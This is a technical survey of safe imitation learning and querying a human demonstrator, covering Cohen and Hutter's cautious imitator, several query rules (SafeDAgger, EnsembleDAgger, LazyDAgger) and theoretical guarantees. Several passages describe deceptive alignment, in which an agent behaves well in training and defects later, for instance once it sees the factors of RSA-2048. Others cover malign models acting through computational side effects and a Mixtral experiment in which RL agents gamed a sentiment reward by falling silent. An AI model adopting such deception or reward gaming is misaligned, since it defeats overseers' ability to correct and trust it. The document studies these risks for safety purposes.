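Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, a scenario from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) in which training produces a network containing an agent with its own goal. The agent behaves well during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its goal once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper's examples concern reinforcement learning, and that Hubinger and colleagues claim only that deceptive alignment might happen. They adapt the argument to imitation and object to two of its steps.

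They first question why the agent would believe it lives in a lasting world. Training favours the agent only if it helps the network make an accurate prediction now. The agent needs to understand the world to predict people, but it has never seen its own choices affect anything outside the current computation. A simpler set of beliefs, in which nothing it does matters after the prediction, would work just as well.

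In the 2021 comments, Hubinger argued that a model with access to text from the internet could work out the date and much else about its situation, and so learn whether it was still in training. That knowledge helps an agent that already cares about what happens later. But the argument doesn't explain why training would produce such an agent, which is the step Cohen and Hutter dispute.

Their other objection is that the agent couldn't protect itself from training. Some part of the network has to work out what a human would do, and during training the agent's only useful job is to approve the result. A component that always outputs "yes" would do that job just as well, so training should gradually remove the agent and use its parameters for something more useful. Cohen and Hutter compare this with a network that learns to name the subjects of pictures and the artists of audio recordings, then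 loses its skill with audio over time if training continues with pictures alone. The agent can't steer this process because its only acceptable choice is to approve, while training adjusts a large number of parameters.

Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on the design of the network. It becomes more complicated if the agent shares parameters with the part that imitates people, although they think a version of it still works. It also doesn't protect a Bayesian imitator, because Bayes' rule changes the weight given to each model but not the model's contents. A malign model therefore remains intact until it errs.

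### Attacks that the theorems leave out

The theorems assume that a query takes no extra time and that the demonstrator can always answer. But a car that stops in the middle of a bend to ask could cause the accident the query was meant to prevent. Kosoy's sketch assumes that querying never makes safe behaviour unsafe, which Kosoy flagged as questionable. Christiano worried about many systems stopping to ask at the same moment. A malign model in the top set could cause such a halt by blocking every action just once.

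The demonstrator is also vulnerable to the imitator. The theorems treat her policy as a fixed rule that covers every possible history, including those in which the imitator has exhausted, misled or injured her. If she gives bad answers after being misled, the imitator should, by definition, copy them. While the correct model remains in the top set, the imitator can't injure her through an action she would never take, but ordinary actions might still exhaust her. Holtman suggested using causal models instead, which can represent a demonstrator whose policy changes in response to the imitator.

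The two theorems about whole histories also require that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. Kosoy pointed out that a person taking an action and a machine taking it are physically different events, which an attacker might exploit. Malign models have only limited control over who acts. By disagreeing, they can make the demonstrator act at a moment of their choosing, but they can't prevent a query that other models trigger.

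The most direct attack uses the side effects of running a model. The imitator has to run a model to find out what it predicts, and this uses electricity, produces heat and changes the contents of memory. Kosoy warned that a malign model might affect the world through these side effects, and Cohen agreed that the problem was worth noting. The query rule offers no protection, because it only compares the models' predictions. The model's weight wouldn't matter as long as the imitator ran it. Kosoy considered homomorphic encryption the best defence available. It lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, which would make it much harder for a program to produce a chosen physical effect.

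Cohen and Hutter discuss the side effects of computation in reply to a different argument, about an agent that directs a predictor's attention. Engineers build computers so that ordinary computations don't disturb the hardware or its surroundings. An agent that had never seen its computations affect the outside world would have no reason to look for a way to make them do so, and the first such effect is very unlikely to happen by accident. This reasoning suits an agent that cares only about accurate prediction, but it is less reassuring about the beings in Christiano's story, who suspect from the start that they are running on someone else's computer and want to influence the world outside it.

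## Other guarantees obtained by asking for help

The Bayesian imitator tries to make whole histories unfold as they would have under the demonstrator. Its guarantees are weak partly because this goal is demanding. Other agents also query the demonstrator when uncertain, but have different goals. One tries only to survive as often as she does. Others try to get at least as much reward as she would, or as much as possible.

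### Surviving as often as the demonstrator

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that must avoid catastrophe, which they define as irreparable harm. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or queries the demonstrator and carries out her answer. The payoff of an action is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

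Most online learning theory instead adds payoffs up and requires only that the average loss per round shrinks to 0, which isn't enough here. An average loss of 1/√T over T rounds shrinks to 0 as T grows, but over a million rounds it is 0.001 per round, and the chance of surviving them all is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the demonstrator's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's, and require it to approach 0. This requirement is trivial if the demonstrator almost never survives, because the difference is then tiny even for an agent that always fails. In their conference slides, they avoid this problem by defining regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two chances.

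The agent never observes its payoffs, because nobody can see how close a safe round came to disaster, so it has to learn from the demonstrator's answers. Plaut and colleagues represent each situation as a point in n-dimensional space and assume that her answer in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Specifically, taking the action she would choose in a different situation lowers the agent's chance of surviving the round by at most L times the distance between the two points, compared with taking the action she would choose in the current one. The agent doesn't need to know the constant L.

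Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. The proof represents each situation as a random point on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into f equal sections. In every section, one of two actions is always safe. The other is safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. The safe action in one section gives no information about the next, so the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't queried.

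Suppose L is 1 and a run has a million rounds, divided into 10,000 sections, with 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections have no query, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, and survives about once in 77,000 runs. The demonstrator always survives. For any agent that queries less and less often, the number of sections can be chosen so that the chance of survival approaches 0 as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues conclude that an agent must either keep querying at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe.

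### When the demonstrator's policy is learnable

The demonstrator in this proof is hard to learn from because her choices in the 10,000 sections are unrelated to one another. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that her policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. With two actions, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. A class that allows any choice in each of f sections has dimension f. The class of rules "go left below some cut-off and right above it" has dimension 1, because no such rule goes right at a low point and left at a higher one.

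They also assume that situations are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension instead. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner even though some policy in the class is always right. It is infinite for the cut-off rules, since the adversary can keep choosing points closer to the cut-off.

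Under either assumption, they give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both approach 0 as the run gets longer. It starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, all with equal weight. Each round then works as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability, the agent queries the demonstrator and lowers the weight of every policy that predicted her answer wrongly.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights and considers the action that this policy recommends.
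3. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the demonstrator chose that action. If the distance is more than r, it queries her, carries out her answer and stores it. If not, it takes the recommended action.

The weights come from Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm, and keep the number of wrong actions to about Trⁿ, ignoring constants and logarithms. The similarity check limits the loss from each wrong action to Lr, so the total loss is at most about LTrⁿ⁺¹. Plaut and colleagues set r to T^(−2/(2n+1)), so the loss shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) while the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

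Suppose a single number describes each situation, L is 1 and there are a million rounds. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent takes about 100 wrong actions, each lowering its chance of survival by at most 1 in 10,000. The total loss is about 1 per cent, and the agent queries in about 10 per cent of rounds. With ten numbers per situation, the loss is about 52 per cent and the agent queries in 72 per cent of rounds. The run would have to last 10⁴² rounds for the query rate to fall to 10 per cent.

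The algorithm also requires a lot of computation. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference because it is often intractable in complex environments, but their algorithm has to update every policy on its list. The list could contain about 10⁵⁶ policies for a class of dimension 10 and the first example's value of r. They leave open whether a faster algorithm exists.

The guarantee relies heavily on the similarity assumption. Without it, a wrong action could be fatal even in a situation almost identical to a familiar one. The agent would then have to make no mistakes, which Plaut and colleagues prove impossible even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread situations. The Bayesian imitator's theorems depend on the prior weight of the correct model rather than on nearby situations being alike.

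Their measure of regret also leaves out part of the compounding-error problem. It compares the agent with the demonstrator on the same sequence of situations, even if the agent's own actions led to them. If the agent drives onto a frozen lake where even the demonstrator would probably crash, the measure counts its later steps there as no worse than hers, although she would never have driven onto the lake.

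Plaut and colleagues ended the paper by asking whether an agent could earn high reward in a single run where its actions can permanently change its state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) answered yes in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They give an algorithm for environments with irreversible effects and infinitely many states, and its regret and number of queries both grow more slowly than the length of the run. The algorithm also relies on transferring knowledge between similar states. Its guarantee is weaker in one respect, because total regret may keep growing as long as the average per step approaches 0.

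### Learning to do better than the demonstrator

Before sketching the query rule for deterministic demonstrators, Vanessa Kosoy studied an agent that aims for the highest reward any policy could earn. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two environments to show why this is difficult. In one, action a earns a point at every step, while action b leads to a trap, a state where the agent never earns anything again. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't avoid the trap in both. An agent that learns in the usual way, by trying every action, eventually falls into every trap it encounters.

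Kosoy's agent can ask the demonstrator to act in its place. In every state, the demonstrator must never take an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some fixed q. She can otherwise perform badly. If the agent is choosing between slot machines and none of them is dangerous, a demonstrator who picks one at random meets both conditions, but an agent that always queried her would earn far less than it could.

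The agent begins with N equally weighted hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the demonstrator's policy. It divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random in proportion to the weights and plans to follow the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any other hypothesis assigns zero probability to the demonstrator taking that action. If one does, the agent queries her instead. It updates the weights after every observation and permanently discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold, η.

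With Kosoy's agent, as with the minimum rule, one surviving model can block an action by giving it a probability of 0. The two differ in how they treat actions that no model blocks. Suppose the demonstrator takes the motorway on 5 per cent of journeys and a slower road on the rest, and both are safe. An imitator that has learned her policy also takes the motorway 5 per cent of the time, whereas Kosoy's agent treats her occasional choice as evidence that the motorway is safe and learns to take it every time.

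The number of queries is limited because each one is informative. The agent usually queries when one surviving hypothesis assigns a probability of more than q to the demonstrator taking some action and another assigns it zero. Both hypotheses have a weight of at least η, so her answer provides information of at least order ηq on average. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of queries is of order ln N/(ηq). Lowering η makes the agent query more but reduces the risk of discarding the correct hypothesis, which is at most η(N − 1).

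In Kosoy's setting, a reward n steps in the future is worth γⁿ times an immediate one, so the agent in effect plans about h = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With a suitable η, the average regret per step shrinks as h^(−1/4) and the number of queries grows as h^(1/4). For h = 1,000,000, h^(−1/4) is about 0.03 and h^(1/4) is about 32.

However, the factors that multiply them are large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, q is 0.1, and a non-fatal mistake loses about one step's reward. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the regret bound is informative only when h exceeds about 55 million. The theorem also requires a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to know γ in advance.

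The first condition on the demonstrator is also strict, since someone who makes a fatal mistake once in a million steps doesn't meet it. The Bayesian imitator is guaranteed only to behave as the demonstrator would, so its guarantee doesn't require her to be safe.

### A pessimist that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst of its leading environment models, aims to earn at least as much reward as the demonstrator. To decide whether to query her, it draws one environment model and one demonstrator model at random in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates how much reward the modelled demonstrator would earn in that environment. The demonstrator chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case reward is 0.

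Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the demonstrator's, while the query probability approaches 0. They don't say how quickly. In environments as general as theirs, traps rule out any general bound on regret.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, including ones the designers haven't thought of. For any such event, one can define a copy of the correct environment model in which all rewards stop forever once the event occurs. Until then, the copy makes the same predictions as the correct model, so the data can't lower its weight relative to the correct model. As long as the copy is among the leading models, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of 0, so the agent does something else or queries the demonstrator.

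Let v be the prior weight of this copy, and let β be the share of the posterior weight that the leading models must cover. The chance that the agent's own action ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/v. If v is 10⁻¹² and we accept a 1 per cent chance of failure, the leading models must cover all but 10⁻¹⁴ of the posterior weight. Events that take longer to describe have a smaller v, so the agent must be more pessimistic to avoid them.

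This theorem applies equally to good and bad new events, and it gives no protection against a kind of accident that has already happened. But the designers don't have to define "bad", and the demonstrator doesn't have to recognise danger, as long as she wouldn't cause the new event herself.

Cohen and Hutter use a simple example to show that an agent can remain distinguishable from its demonstrator however pessimistic it is. The demonstrator tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so an observer can eventually tell the two apart with certainty. The agent's preference for heads is reasonable, but a designer who wants events to unfold as they would under the demonstrator can't ensure this by increasing pessimism.

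### Why a limit on divergence can be cheap to satisfy

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues explain in detail why limiting an agent's KL divergence from its base policy may not keep the agent close to the demonstrator when the base policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitator.

If the base policy gives some course of action a probability p, an agent can make it certain with a divergence of ln(1/p) from the base policy. A limit of 20 nats (the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural) therefore lets the agent make certain anything to which the base policy gives a probability of at least one in 485 million. Such a limit would be reassuring only if the base policy were the demonstrator's own.

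Unlike distances, divergences don't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the demonstrator never takes some action, while both the imitator and the agent take it 1 per cent of the time. The agent's divergence from the imitator is 0 and the demonstrator's is only about 0.01, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bayesian imitator gives some probability to reward-seeking behaviour whenever something new happens. Their imitator considers all computer programs as models, and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that predicts the demonstrator can be changed so that it pursues the agent's reward once some event has occurred. The new program needs extra bits to describe the event, the reward and a method for finding good actions. If this takes 50 bits, the changed program has 2⁻⁵⁰ times the weight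 of the original. Both make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data changes this ratio.

When the event happens, programs that now pursue the reward together hold at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of the imitator's weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. If an agent switches to this policy, its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the run is at most 50 ln 2, or about 35 nats, however long the run is. Unlike the malign models considered earlier, these programs don't need to contain an agent that waits for an opportunity, because reinforcement learning finds the behaviour and makes it likely.

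More training data hardly helps, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet, even though they become rarer as the record grows. For example, reaching step 10¹⁰⁰ of a run is a new event, and it takes very few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could follow the imitator until such an event without using any of its budget, then use the budget afterwards.

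A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, would be worse than a KL limit. With a total variation limit of 0.01, an agent could carry out a disastrous plan in 1 per cent of runs even if the demonstrator never would and the base policy copied her perfectly, whereas a finite KL limit would prevent this.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent and the original Mixtral continued a transcript between a teacher and a student, with the agent writing the teacher's lines and Mixtral writing the student's. After each student reply, a separate program rewarded the agent with a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

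The base policy was also the original Mixtral. The researchers designed the agent's network to keep total divergence within a limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They did three training runs with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but excluded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, which earned 0.5. Shorter exchanges left room for more replies, and so more rewards. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies in. It used much of the budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted that the pattern would continue, so staying silent used little more. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't ensure that every reply was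 empty, but it still moved the conversation some way towards silence.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first of each pair. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | First judged better (%) | First judged more complex or unpredictable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against original Mixtral | 15.3 | 29.0 |
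| 20-nat agent against original Mixtral | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7 | 14.3 |

They also trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the average divergence per token is low.

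A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, Mixtral assigned this silence too high a probability, and the agent exploited the error. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they didn't measure how often real teachers behave this way.

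The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to a simple pattern for a one-time penalty and then continue it with little further penalty. It doesn't show that seeking the highest reward is itself a simple pattern, which the theorem also requires, because silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward. Mixtral also isn't explicitly a Bayesian imitator, and the results come from one task and a few training runs.

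### Replacing the base policy with a cautious imitator

Using the cautious imitator as the base policy closes this loophole. As long as the correct model is in the top set, programs that switch to seeking reward can't raise the imitator's probability for an action above the demonstrator's, so no finite budget allows an action she would never take. If she would take a course of action once in a billion runs, making it certain requires at least ln 10⁹, or 20.7 nats, which exceeds a 20-nat budget.

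When the models disagree, the agent may still have to ask for help. A designer could score any unfinished run as 0 so that the agent would act whenever its budget allowed.

Staying close to a person's policy also limits how far the agent can outperform people. The researchers couldn't test this repair because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator at the scale of a language model. They suggest that several separately trained models might replace the top set. But they hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the plausible hypotheses.

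The table compares the designs. T is the number of steps, n is the number of values that describe a situation, and h is how many steps ahead the agent in effect plans.

| Design | Goal | Assumption about the demonstrator | Assumption about the model class | What is bounded | How queries scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious imitator (2022) | Act as the demonstrator would | For bounds on whole histories, her choices don't depend on who took earlier actions | Countable, and contains her policy | Divergence from her behaviour, and the chance of events she would never cause | At most of order T^(2/3) |
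| Plaut and colleagues, avoiding catastrophe | Survive as often as she does | Her answers are nearly as safe in similar situations | Known policy class with finite VC dimension and well-spread situations, or finite Littlestone dimension | Loss in the chance of survival, on the same situations | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms |
| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible dynamics | High reward in a single run | Knowledge transfers between similar states | Standard online learning assumptions | Total regret, which grows more slowly than T | More slowly than T |
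| Kosoy | Nearly the highest possible reward | Never enters a trap, and takes an optimal action with a probability above q | Finite, and contains the true pair of environment and demonstrator policy | Regret against the best policy | h^(1/4) |
| Pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter | At least her reward, without causing new kinds of event | None beyond having a policy in the class | Countable, and contains her policy, the true environment and copies whose rewards stop after an event | Chance of causing a given new event | Query probability approaches 0, at no stated rate |
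| Reward with a KL limit, by Cohen and colleagues | High reward while staying close to her policy | Would not cause the outcomes that the designer wants to avoid | As for the cautious imitator | Divergence from her policy | No separate bound |

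## Query rules for trained networks

The cautious imitator needs the posterior weight of every demonstrator model, which nobody can compute when the models include every possible program. Engineers usually have one or a few trained networks without posterior weights, so they decide when to query from cruder signals, such as a prediction of the imitator's error or disagreement between networks.

### Predicting the imitator's error

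*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which adds a second network to DAgger. This network predicts whether the imitator's steering differs from the demonstrator's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. If it predicts a smaller difference, the imitator drives. Otherwise the demonstrator takes over, and only the states where she drives are added to the training data.

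They tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator. The demonstrator was a program that could read the positions of all the cars, while the imitator saw only a camera image. An imitator trained only by behaviour cloning drove the test tracks perfectly when the error predictor could hand control to the demonstrator, which drove 7.11 per cent of the time without traffic and 10.81 per cent with it. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the imitator drove perfectly by itself.

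The saving during training is harder to judge. SafeDAgger added 70,000 labelled examples over the three rounds, while DAgger collected up to 390,000 per round, so labelling everything DAgger collected would have taken up to 1.17 million answers. But Zhang and Cho trained DAgger on a random selection of 70,000, and the demonstrator would have needed to label only those. With the same number of added examples, SafeDAgger learned faster because it chose more useful ones.

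The error predictor is a trained network, so it can be wrong in unfamiliar states. Zhang and Cho expected it to be more robust than the imitator, partly because telling a crowded road from an empty one is easier than steering. But its input comes from the imitator's own image-processing layers. If those layers fail to detect a cyclist, the imitator may steer badly and the predictor may miss the error. Zhang and Cho also trained a version to predict errors one second ahead, because a human demonstrator would need some warning, and it showed a similar trend.

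### Disagreement within an ensemble

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) replaces the single imitator with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. The ensemble's action is the average of the networks' actions, and the variance among those actions measures what the paper calls doubt. The imitator acts only if the doubt is below one threshold and its action differs from the demonstrator's by less than a second threshold.

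Menda and colleagues added the doubt rule because comparing actions can be misleading. In one test, ten networks learned to balance a pendulum, and each rule let the imitator act in the same share of all possible states. Under the comparison rule, these states were widely scattered, because the imitator's action sometimes matched the demonstrator's by chance in states it had never learned about. The doubt rule kept the imitator close to familiar states. In a simulated running task, the doubt rule also let the imitator learn more for a given loss in performance during training.

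This method doesn't reduce the number of queries, and Menda and colleagues say they didn't aim to. The demonstrator has to supply an action at every step, because the program either compares it with the imitator's or executes it. Using the doubt rule alone would require fewer queries but would allow large errors in familiar states. The doubt rule also assumes that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones, which fails if the demonstrator herself often has to pass close to danger.

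*CubeDAgger* (2025), a method for robots that must stay stable while moving, still uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline. There too, the demonstrator supplies an action at every step so that a handover doesn't have to wait for a person to react. The software-repair agents described earlier didn't choose their handovers by uncertainty.

Variance also gives a lone outlier less weight as the ensemble grows. If one network's steering angle differs by 10 degrees from an angle on which all the others agree, the standard deviation is 4 degrees in an ensemble of five but only 1 degree in an ensemble of 100. Adding networks that agree with the majority therefore makes a query less likely, even if the outlier is the only network that is right. Under the minimum rule, a single model in the top set can block an action however many others support it.

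### Deciding when to hand back control

A person who helps a robot has to stop what she is doing, work out what the robot is up to and take the controls. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, therefore measure her burden as

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of her actions),

where L is the time a switch takes, measured in actions. Each intervention needs two switches. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each cost only 4L + 20.

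SafeDAgger uses the same error predictor to start and end an intervention, so control can pass back and forth rapidly. LazyDAgger starts an intervention in the same way. While the demonstrator is in control, however, it compares her actions directly with those the imitator would have taken, and it returns control only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. During training, it also adds noise to her actions so that the data cover a wider range of states.

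In three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger made 79, 56 and 46 per cent fewer switches than SafeDAgger. Its imitator performed about as well as DAgger's with 88 per cent fewer demonstrator actions. LazyDAgger reduced the total burden compared with SafeDAgger for any L in the first task, but only for L above 4.3 in the second and 7.6 in the third. In the third task, SafeDAgger used much less help from the demonstrator, but its imitator also performed worse.

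Hoque and colleagues then had a robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with a person available to help. They trained the robot on 20 demonstrations and didn't update it during the test. The table gives totals for ten attempts with each method.

| Method | Successes | Switches | Person's actions | Robot's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no help | 0 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger's rule | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
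| LazyDAgger's rule | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

LazyDAgger's rule required more actions from the person but fewer switches, so it was less of a burden whenever a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action. Most of SafeDAgger's failures happened because the robot used up its 15 allowed actions. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask for help when its action was far from the one the person would have chosen. A better rule for ending interventions can't prevent such failures. Two failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 56 per cent, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common these errors are.

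### Querying efficiently when runs can restart

None of these experiments establishes a limit on the number of queries in a new task, but theory can if the environment restarts. Judah and colleagues showed in 2014 that an imitator that chooses which states to ask about can need fewer answers than one that learns from complete recordings. They did this by reducing imitation to ordinary active learning, in which unlabelled examples are easy to get and only the labels a program requests are counted.

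Suppose each situation is a random point between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator goes left below some cut-off and right above it. Finding the cut-off to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels at randomly chosen points. A program that always asks about the middle of the remaining interval needs ten, because each answer halves the interval.

Suppose a run has 100 steps, each with its own cut-off, and we want at most a 1 per cent chance of any mistake in the run. An error rate of 0.0001 per step is enough. Reaching it takes about 14 well-chosen queries per step, or 1,400 in all. Learning from recordings instead would take roughly 10,000 runs, containing a million of the demonstrator's actions. But the program still needs a supply of situations to choose its queries from. If it learns the steps in order and collects 10,000 situations for each, it has to restart the environment about a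 million times, so active querying saves the demonstrator's time but not the program's.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* extends the idea to demonstrators whose answers are noisy. Its algorithm queries when the data so far don't settle which action is best. The limit on queries is higher if the best policy often visits states where two actions are almost equally good, because telling those actions apart takes many noisy answers. Like the cut-off example, this analysis assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates.

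### When networks make the same mistake

The minimum rule's safety depends on the top set containing a correct model, not on how many models it contains. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vlad Mikulik objected that an ensemble of networks may contain no correct model. Networks with the same design and data may also share the same odd errors. They would then agree despite being wrong, and the imitator would act without querying the demonstrator.

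Shared errors limit how much a larger ensemble can help. Suppose every network errs in the same half a per cent of situations, and in the rest each network errs independently half a per cent of the time. A single network is then wrong about 1 per cent of the time. Adding a second network halves the rate of undetected errors, because both are wrong together only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Adding more networks, even a hundred, hardly lowers that rate further.

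The same limit appears when an action is a number. A network's squared error, averaged over possible training runs, is the sum of its variance and its squared bias. The variance comes from differences between runs, while the bias is the error of the networks' average prediction. Disagreement within an ensemble measures only the variance. Suppose that small networks have a variance of 4 and a squared bias of 4, while large ones have a variance of 0.1 and a squared bias of 1. The large networks' total error is about seven times lower, but their disagreement is 40 times lower. A doubt threshold tuned on the small networks would therefore trigger very few queries from the large ones, even where their remaining error was serious.

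In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger said there was strong evidence that networks from the same training process behave alike, and that very large networks tend to have low variance, which would probably keep falling as they grew. If so, agreement between networks becomes weaker evidence that they are correct as the networks get larger. But low overall variance is only indirect evidence about rare, dangerous errors. Measuring that risk would require counting how often separately trained networks choose the same wrong action in unfamiliar situations.

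The training method can produce shared errors too. Suppose the demonstrator turns left or right at a fork with equal probability. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the two, which is to go straight ahead into the barrier. Ten networks trained this way would all agree on that wrong action. Menda and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the demonstrator mainly favours one action in each state.

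Their evidence that an ensemble resembles Bayesian inference is also limited. They fitted a curve to eight points with several methods, rescaled each method's uncertainty so that the totals matched, and compared the results with those of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian way of fitting curves. Ensembles came closest by eye. The test therefore shows that an ensemble's uncertainty was highest in roughly the right places, but not that it was large enough, which matters because a query rule compares the uncertainty with a threshold.

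Mikulik still thought an ensemble was safer than a single network. Cohen accepted that the networks' errors might be correlated and said he claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

### One model or a posterior?

Bayesian updating keeps track of every model. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually until the network performs well. In the 2021 comments, Hubinger described this as a local search that finds whichever model that performs well is easiest to reach. If that model is malign, having a correct one elsewhere doesn't help. He saw no easy way to make a local search return the top models instead of just one.

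Vanessa Kosoy thought the contrast was too sharp, arguing that any effective learning method must approximate Bayesian inference in the sense that it learns from a reasonable amount of data, relative to some broad prior. Kosoy suggested that varying the starting weights, or adding noise during training, might yield something like the top set. Hubinger's point about similar networks is a reply to this suggestion.

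Another of Kosoy's suggestions seems better suited to the problem of shared errors. For each prediction, engineers could train a second model to make the opposite prediction, then compare how long the training takes or how large the weights become. If the opposite prediction is almost as easy to learn, the data don't determine which prediction is correct. This method deliberately searches for a model that predicts differently, instead of relying on a random start to produce one. It would take a lot of compute, since each prediction requires more training.

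Kosoy also proposed training a predictor to abstain. It would practise in a large number of artificial environments, where the true probabilities are available. Abstaining, which means querying the demonstrator, earns 0. A prediction earns

1 − (1 − δ) × max (p + ε)/(q + ε),

where p is the predicted probability of an outcome, q is its true probability, the maximum is over all outcomes, and δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. Giving a probability of 0.5 to something that never happens earns about −45. A predictor that could make only these two kinds of prediction should abstain unless the chance of the bad one is below about 1 in 450.

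The formula penalizes probabilities that are too high much more than ones that are too low, which is meant to give the same protection as the minimum rule. Kosoy said the details were probably not quite right. Hubinger made the more basic objection that training on a reward doesn't guarantee a model that pursues that reward, and that with only one model, there is no top set containing a correct model whose approval is needed.

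Kosoy answered that we could test the result. If a predictor completes 3,000 independent trial runs without a serious error, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about one run in 1,000. This holds only if later runs come from the same source as the trials. Hubinger thought a malign model could tell later runs from trials. It might wait to misbehave, for example, until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored. Testers couldn't include the factors in a trial because they don't know them.

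In Kosoy's proposal, however, the predictor would train only on artificial environments, with no information about the real world. If the real world were like another draw from the same source, no signal could distinguish it from training. Hubinger doubted that such a system could compete with one trained on real data. By the end, they agreed that the difficulty lay in the argument's need for realizability, which here means that the prior could have produced the real environment. Hubinger seriously questioned whether that assumption would hold in practice.

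### The cost of running many models

Paul Christiano raised a problem that would remain even if training could find the top models. He compared training a network to finding the single most probable model, and expected efficient systems to run only one model most of the time. Running enough models for Kosoy's query rule could multiply the computation needed for each decision by the ratio of the prior weight on malign models to the prior weight on correct ones, which he had already argued could be enormous.

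Kosoy replied that an efficient program could probably consider several plausible hypotheses without running them all in full. A malign model would do this itself, because it has to track both its own plans and the demonstrator's behaviour. Christiano pointed out that nobody knew how to write such a program. A malign model also has an easier task, since it can reason about a short list of possibilities, while the imitator needs a list broad enough to include the correct one.

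In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 post, Abram Demski suggests requiring agreement among about ten models if each ordinary training run has a 10 per cent chance of producing a safe one, and among about 10,000 if the chance is 0.01 per cent. These numbers are somewhat low, because ten independent runs at 10 per cent produce at least one safe model only 65 per cent of the time. A 99 per cent chance of at least one safe model takes 44 runs at 10 per cent and about 46,000 at 0.01 per cent.

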